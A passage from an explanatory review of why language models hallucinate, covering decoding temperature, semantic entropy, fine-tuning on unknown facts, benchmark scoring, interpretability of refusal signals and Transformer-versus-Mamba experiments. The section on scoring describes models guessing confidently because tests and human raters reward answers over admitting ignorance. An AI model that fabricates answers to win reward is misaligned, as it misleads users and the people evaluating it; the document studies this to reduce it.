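With the 1.3-billion-weight model, this removed most of the errors that sampling added. The error rate was 42.1%, compared with 52.4% for ordinary top-p and 39.9% for greedy decoding. About 7% of the texts ended in repetition, compared with 0.2% for ordinary top-p and 33% for greedy decoding. Lowering top-p for the whole text would also reduce errors, but Lee and colleagues found that their method gave more varied text at the same error rate.

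Delayed beam search relies on the same idea and limits randomness to the first token of a sentence. Its precision in the human evaluation was 50.2%, compared with 41.4% for top-k, which supports the view that randomness does less harm at the start. But early words can also cause errors. In "Toronto is the capital of Canada", the mistake depends on the first word, which both methods choose at their most random setting.

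These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, none of which had been trained on human preferences, so they don't show how much temperature matters for a current assistant. Reinforcement learning changes a model's probabilities, and it made GPT-4 less calibrated. If a newer model assigns its top answer a probability of 99% instead of 70%, sampling will rarely pick anything else, and temperature will make little difference. Repeating the test on a current model, with the same questions at each temperature, would show whether the gap of 12 to 15 points has shrunk.

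### Surveys that blame opposite settings

Two surveys from 2026 give contradictory accounts of decoding. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn that high temperatures and top-p sampling raise the risk of false statements, and recommend low settings for factual work. *Hallucinations in LLMs* instead attributes false statements to greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures. It argues that these methods commit to the most probable token even when it is wrong, and then build on the mistake. In its example, a model calls a lawyer a doctor and then describes an invented medical career.

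Both effects can occur, as the two versions of the Canadian example show. Low temperatures reduce errors when the true answer is ranked first and increase them when a false one is. Greedy decoding led to fewer errors than sampling in the tests by Dziri and by Lee, which indicates that the first case was more common in the models they tested. In Massarelli's test, the two methods had about the same precision. *Hallucinations in LLMs* claims that low temperatures increase hallucination but reports no comparable measurements, so its claim should not be taken as a general rule.

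Its point about confidence is still useful. A model that always calls the person a doctor looks more reliable than one that alternates between doctor and lawyer, even though only the second is ever right.

### Unlucky draws and missing knowledge

Separating two kinds of error helps settle the disagreement. In the first, the model ranks the right answer highest, but sampling picks another token. In the second, the model has no information about the answer, as with the birthday of a person its training data never mentions. If it gives all 365 dates the same score, dividing the scores by a temperature leaves them equal. Greedy decoding then picks a date arbitrarily and is wrong 364 times in 365, as often as sampling.

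Suppose a model answers 100 questions at a temperature of 1. For 80 of them, it gives the right answer a probability of 95%, and for the other 20 it can only guess among hundreds of possibilities. Sampling produces about four wrong answers to the first 80 questions and nearly 20 to the other 20. Greedy decoding removes those four errors but leaves the rest.

The same limit applies to self-consistency, a popular remedy in which a model answers a question several times and a program picks the most frequent answer. Like a low temperature, voting favours the answer the model already scores highest. Pesaranghader and Li describe a model that reads a company's profit margin from a report five times, giving 18.5% in four attempts and 22% in one, so the vote discards the 22%. In the Canadian example at a temperature of 1, Ottawa would win at least three of five votes 84% of the time, compared with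 70.5% for a single draw. If Toronto had the highest score instead, it would win just as often.

A widespread misconception, such as GPT-3's claim about cracking knuckles and arthritis, is neither kind of error, because the model has a definite answer that is false.

According to Krishnamurthy, decoding settings change how often a model hallucinates but not its underlying probabilities. This is a reason to call randomness a contributing cause rather than a root cause, because sampling can select a false continuation only if the model already assigns it some probability.

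### Different answers at a temperature of zero

Users often set the temperature to zero to get the same answer every time, but the answer can still change. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Imagine a computer that keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001.

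A model's scores come from a very large number of such sums. Providers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can affect how the hardware divides the work and in what order it adds the numbers. The resulting differences in scores are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens ranks first when their scores are nearly equal. The model then continues from a different prefix, and two answers to the same prompt may have little in common by the end.

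A model may therefore repeat an answer that is wrong, and it may give different answers for reasons other than a high temperature. Pesaranghader and Li point out that someone who runs an open-weight model has full control over temperature, top-k and top-p, while users of a closed model can change only the settings its provider exposes.

### Using variation to detect guesses

Randomness also helps detect hallucinations. A user might have believed DeepSeek-V3 if it had given the same date three times, but three different dates are a clear sign of guessing. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024.

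The model first answers the same question several times with sampling switched on. A second program then groups the answers by meaning. It can do this by testing whether each of two answers entails the other, or, in the version that Pesaranghader and Li describe, by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

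$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c).$$

If all the answers have the same meaning, the entropy is zero. If four out of five name Ottawa and one names Toronto, it is 0.50. If all five have different meanings, it is 1.61, the maximum for five samples.

Grouping by meaning matters because a model can express one answer in many ways. A measure based on wording would treat "Ottawa", "It's Ottawa" and "Canada's capital is Ottawa" as three different answers, but their semantic entropy is zero because they mean the same thing.

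The measure works well for the unknown birthday. If the model draws evenly from 365 dates, five answers will all differ 97% of the time. But Pesaranghader and Li warn that entropy measures fail completely when the model is consistently wrong, because the probabilities are concentrated on the false answer and the samples agree. A model that has learned the myth about cracking knuckles could repeat it in every sample and score zero.

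The sampling temperature affects the result too. Suppose Toronto has the highest score in the Canadian example. Five samples all name Toronto about 17% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 52% of the time at 0.5. When they all agree, the false answer looks certain. At a temperature of zero, almost every question has an entropy of zero, even those the model can only guess at. If the temperature is too high, the samples may disagree even about facts the model has learned well. Users of the method have to calibrate the temperature on questions with known answers.

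High entropy doesn't always indicate an error, either. If a user asks the model to name a red fruit, five samples might name five different fruits and all be correct. Long answers are also harder to check. If a biography contains one invented date among twenty facts, comparing whole biographies won't reveal which fact is invented. Pesaranghader and Li recommend splitting the text into single facts and sampling separately for each, which requires the model to generate many more answers than the user asked for.

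For confident errors, they suggest measuring calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 92% confident on a group of questions but answers only 75% of them correctly, the gap is 17 percentage points. This would show that the model is overconfident in general, but the evaluator must already know the answers to the questions. Calibration error also can't identify which answers in the group are false, because the model expressed about the same confidence in all of them.

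## Causes outside data, exposure bias and decoding

DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday despite an instruction to answer only if it knew. Gaps in the training data can explain why the model lacked the date, but not why it answered instead of declining.

### Teaching a model to answer beyond its knowledge

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed an explanation of hallucination in a talk in April 2023. As The Decoder reported, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of stored facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from the graph. Suppose a fine-tuning example asks for the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model stored this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to report what it has stored. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the graph doesn't contain the answer, *Solo*, the example teaches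 the model to give a film title even though it has none stored. The people who write the examples usually can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has stored.

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made a more general version of the argument. Let $h$ be information that the writer of an example had and the model lacks. A model that imitates such writers perfectly gives a text $x$ the probability

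$$P(x)=\sum_h P(h)\,P(x\mid h).$$

This is equivalent to picking $h$ at random, according to how likely each possibility seems, and then writing as confidently as someone who knew $h$. A writer who has looked up a birthday states it without hedging, so the model picks a date and states it the same way.

WikiBio's references had a similar effect when they mentioned bands that weren't in the infobox. Here the fact is missing from the model's weights instead, so whether a true example is harmful can depend on the model.

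Schulman also predicted that small models would hallucinate more if they trained on a larger model's answers. Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* with two LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion weights. Each model answered trivia questions, and the researchers replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the smaller model on either its own answers or the larger model's. After five passes through the training data, the version trained on its own answers gave 426 wrong answers to 17,524 test questions, and the version trained on the larger model's answers gave 1,134.

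However, the smaller model also gave 861 more correct answers in the second case. The larger model's set contained fewer "I don't know" replies, so it may simply have taught the smaller model to attempt more questions.

Drawing on Schulman's argument, Goldberg (2023) concluded in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that developers need reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and so discourages wrong guesses. A commenter objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, models trained only on written examples hallucinated less than those that also went through reinforcement learning. But that comparison measured faithfulness, by counting made-up information in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, while Goldberg's argument is about questions that a model answers from memory.

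### Varying the share of unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They first sorted questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could already answer them. They put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers from each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts.

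They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the model on separate questions, treating a drop in accuracy as a sign of hallucination. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at its best point, usually after five to ten passes. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised the whole set, accuracy was 38.8%.

The next table shows results for sets that each contained only one kind of fact. The last two columns cover test facts that the original model had answered correctly in all ten greedy attempts.

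| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test facts, best point | All test facts, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answers always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Greedy answers sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only sampled answers ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

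After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of the well-known facts wrong. The length of training alone can't explain this, since 50 passes over known facts did almost no harm. Across the mixed sets, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each 10% of the set made up of unknown facts the model had memorised, and rose by about 0.7 points for each 10% made up of memorised known facts.

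The harm also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning unknown facts about where places are could make the model worse at naming company founders. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned a habit of answering without stored knowledge. Memorising new facts may also have changed the weights so much that it damaged the model's knowledge of old ones. Either would lower accuracy, and the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

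Two follow-up findings support the idea of a habit. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the responses to unfamiliar facts in its training examples. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

If models imitate the replies to unfamiliar examples, changing those replies should reduce hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the examples were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Training for longer also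 stopped reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered.

These experiments used a single model and short questions, so they don't show how much unknown facts matter in a mixture of chat examples with long answers. The harm was also small when training stopped early, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Still, the developers of Llama 3 applied this finding by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Huang and colleagues had already listed this cause in their survey as "capability misalignment", without experimental evidence. This cause supplements the data explanation, because a model must lack a fact before an example can teach it to guess.

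### The expected score of a guess

In the second half of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues address why models still guess after developers have tried to stop them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and declining earns zero. Even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that guessed 1,000 unknown birthdays would gain about three points and make about 997 false statements.

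Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the expected score at four levels of confidence. Declining always scores zero.

| Probability that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
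|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change developers' incentives while the best-known rankings reward guessing. Search tools don't remove the incentive either, because a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

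The arithmetic is sound, but these benchmarks affect a model only if developers train it towards the scores or use them to choose between versions. The link is most direct in reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, because the scoring rule is then part of the training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human preferences. It argues that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

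Penalties can't prevent every false statement. A model that is 95% confident in a popular myth should answer even when an error loses nine points. Benchmark scoring also doesn't explain why base models hallucinate before any such training. Kalai and colleagues attribute those errors to pretraining, partly through their singleton bound. Scoring therefore supplements the data explanation by giving a reason why later training doesn't remove the errors.

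*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can match every computable correct answer on all inputs. This is compatible with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that a model can avoid hallucination by declining to answer, because under the definition Xu and colleagues use, "I don't know" also fails to match the correct answer. Their proof doesn't predict how often any model will fabricate.

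In May 2026 *Nature* published a revised version of the scoring argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It proposes "open rubric" versions of existing tests, which state the penalty for errors and check whether the model adjusts how often it declines to answer. Benchmarks have moved both towards and away from discouraging guesses. AA-Omniscience, introduced in 2025, subtracts a point for each error, so guessing improves a model's expected net score only when its confidence is above 50%. Epoch AI, by contrast, began telling models in August 2026 that errors carry no penalty, and the models almost stopped declining to answer. This supports one of the proposal's assumptions, that models adjust their behaviour to a stated scoring rule.

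### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

A model can decline to answer at the right time only if its internal activity distinguishes facts it can recall from those it can't. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activity into "features", patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

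They found features that push the model towards declining to answer and are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features that suppress them. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about the unknown name Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer during the question about Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

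The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers.

The chess answer is good causal evidence because the researchers changed the signal and a fabrication followed. The explanation of the Karpathy answer rests on fewer tests. The tracing method also simplifies the model and gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Within these limits, the finding adds to the data explanation. A gap in knowledge may lead to either a refusal or a fabrication, depending on whether the model treats the subject as familiar.

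*Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, a personal blog post by kalomaze, reports using a signal from one layer of Qwen3-8B to train models to check their knowledge before answering. This is an early demonstration on a small model, and measuring how much fabrication the method prevents would require a controlled comparison.

### Errors on facts the model can recall

A model can recognise a subject and still fail to use the right fact about it. Hu and colleagues tested models on pairs of similar scientists and added two questions to each problem to separate ignorance from other failures. One question checked whether the model knew that the deciding fact ruled out the wrong scientist, and the other whether it knew that the fact fitted the right one. The table shows how often models chose the wrong scientist.

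| Model | All problems | Both facts known | At least one missed | Both profiles supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 0% |

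At the low reasoning setting, Claude had answered both extra questions correctly for 61% of the problems it got wrong. But it answered both correctly for 76% of all problems, so missing knowledge still raised the risk of error considerably. If its error rate on every problem had been 19.0%, the rate when it knew both facts, it would have made about a fifth fewer errors. At the high setting, the same calculation gives a reduction of more than half. Reasoning seems to have helped Claude mainly with facts it could already recall, so missing knowledge accounted for a larger share of the remaining errors.

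With the scientists' biographical details supplied in profiles (last column), the models made almost no errors, so they could compare two scientists when given the facts. They struggled to retrieve and apply the facts while choosing between two names. This is similar to the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found, although a model that guessed the answer to one of the extra questions correctly would also appear to know a fact it didn't.

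Hu and colleagues had predicted such errors from a theory that frequent associations override the facts in the prompt. In its simplest form, that theory implies that models favour the more famous scientist, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite. GPT-5.2 at its high setting made errors on 8.2% of problems when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and on 13.5% when the wrong scientist was not. They suggest that the misleading associations link a person to a particular award, job or field, but they couldn't test this by counting such links because they didn't have the training data.

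These errors are also hard to detect from inside the model. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often each ranked a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would give 50%. Detectors based on the model's internal activity reached 57% to 66%, and those based on its uncertainty, including semantic entropy, reached 53% to 58%. A checker that could read both scientists' profiles reached 99%. Checking whether a name is familiar to the model offers little help, since both scientists may be familiar and the model can still pick the wrong one.

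### Changing the architecture but not the training data

Surveys also attribute hallucination to the design of the Transformer. Its attention mechanism retrieves whatever earlier text seems relevant, and no separate step checks whether that text is true. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this explanation by comparing two families of models trained on the same text, The Pile. Pythia models use attention, while Mamba models compress the text into a running summary of fixed size, which they update at each token.

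The researchers placed a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital, among unrelated true ones and asked about it. They used 111 facts and put the false line at the beginning, middle or end. This table gives the results for texts of 31 lines.

| Size in weights (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeats the false fact | Mamba repeats it | Mamba gives the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
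| 410 million / 370 million | 94.6% | 50.8% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 97.3% | 70.9% | 21.0% |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 96.4% | 29.4% | 67.6% |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 95.5% | 76.3% | 21.6% |

The gap remained when the researchers counted only facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without the text. The gap also wasn't due to the Mamba models being unable to read the inserted line. When the line contained a true fact that the largest Mamba model didn't know, the model repeated it in seven of eight cases, though eight facts are too few for a firm conclusion.

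Sadi and colleagues count a repeated falsehood as an error, though they add that Mamba's resistance is a drawback when the text is the better source. However, each prompt began with worked examples that asked the model to answer only from the text. "Sydney" was therefore the faithful answer, and the Mamba models made more faithfulness errors because they used what they had stored, although they did better on factuality. The experiment shows that architecture can affect how much weight a model gives to its source, but not that attention makes models hallucinate more in general.

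The two families also differ in other parts of their design and training settings, so attention may not be the only cause of the gap. The gap varied irregularly from pair to pair, and all the models were small and had no training as assistants. Because the training data was the same throughout, the experiment can't show whether data or architecture matters more. The largest Pythia and Mamba models each answered three of 200 difficult questions correctly when given no accompanying text. With scores that low, the test could easily have missed a modest effect of attention on recall.

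In a second experiment, Sadi and colleagues collected 111 answers in which one of three chat models had stated a wrong fact and then added claims that built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well as replacing it with the correct one. Among the 97 answers where the model continued after both changes, later errors appeared in 45% after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked each original question again separately, the models answered only two of the 111 correctly, so their first mistakes came mostly from missing knowledge. In the earlier snowballing tests, by contrast, models usually rejected their own false claims when asked about them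 separately.

Later errors dropped after either replacement, which shows that later claims depend on what the model has already written. But the researchers chose these answers because they contained later errors, so almost any change to the prefix might have reduced them. Sadi and colleagues propose next using questions that the models answer correctly on their own, which would be a fairer test of whether a true replacement helps.
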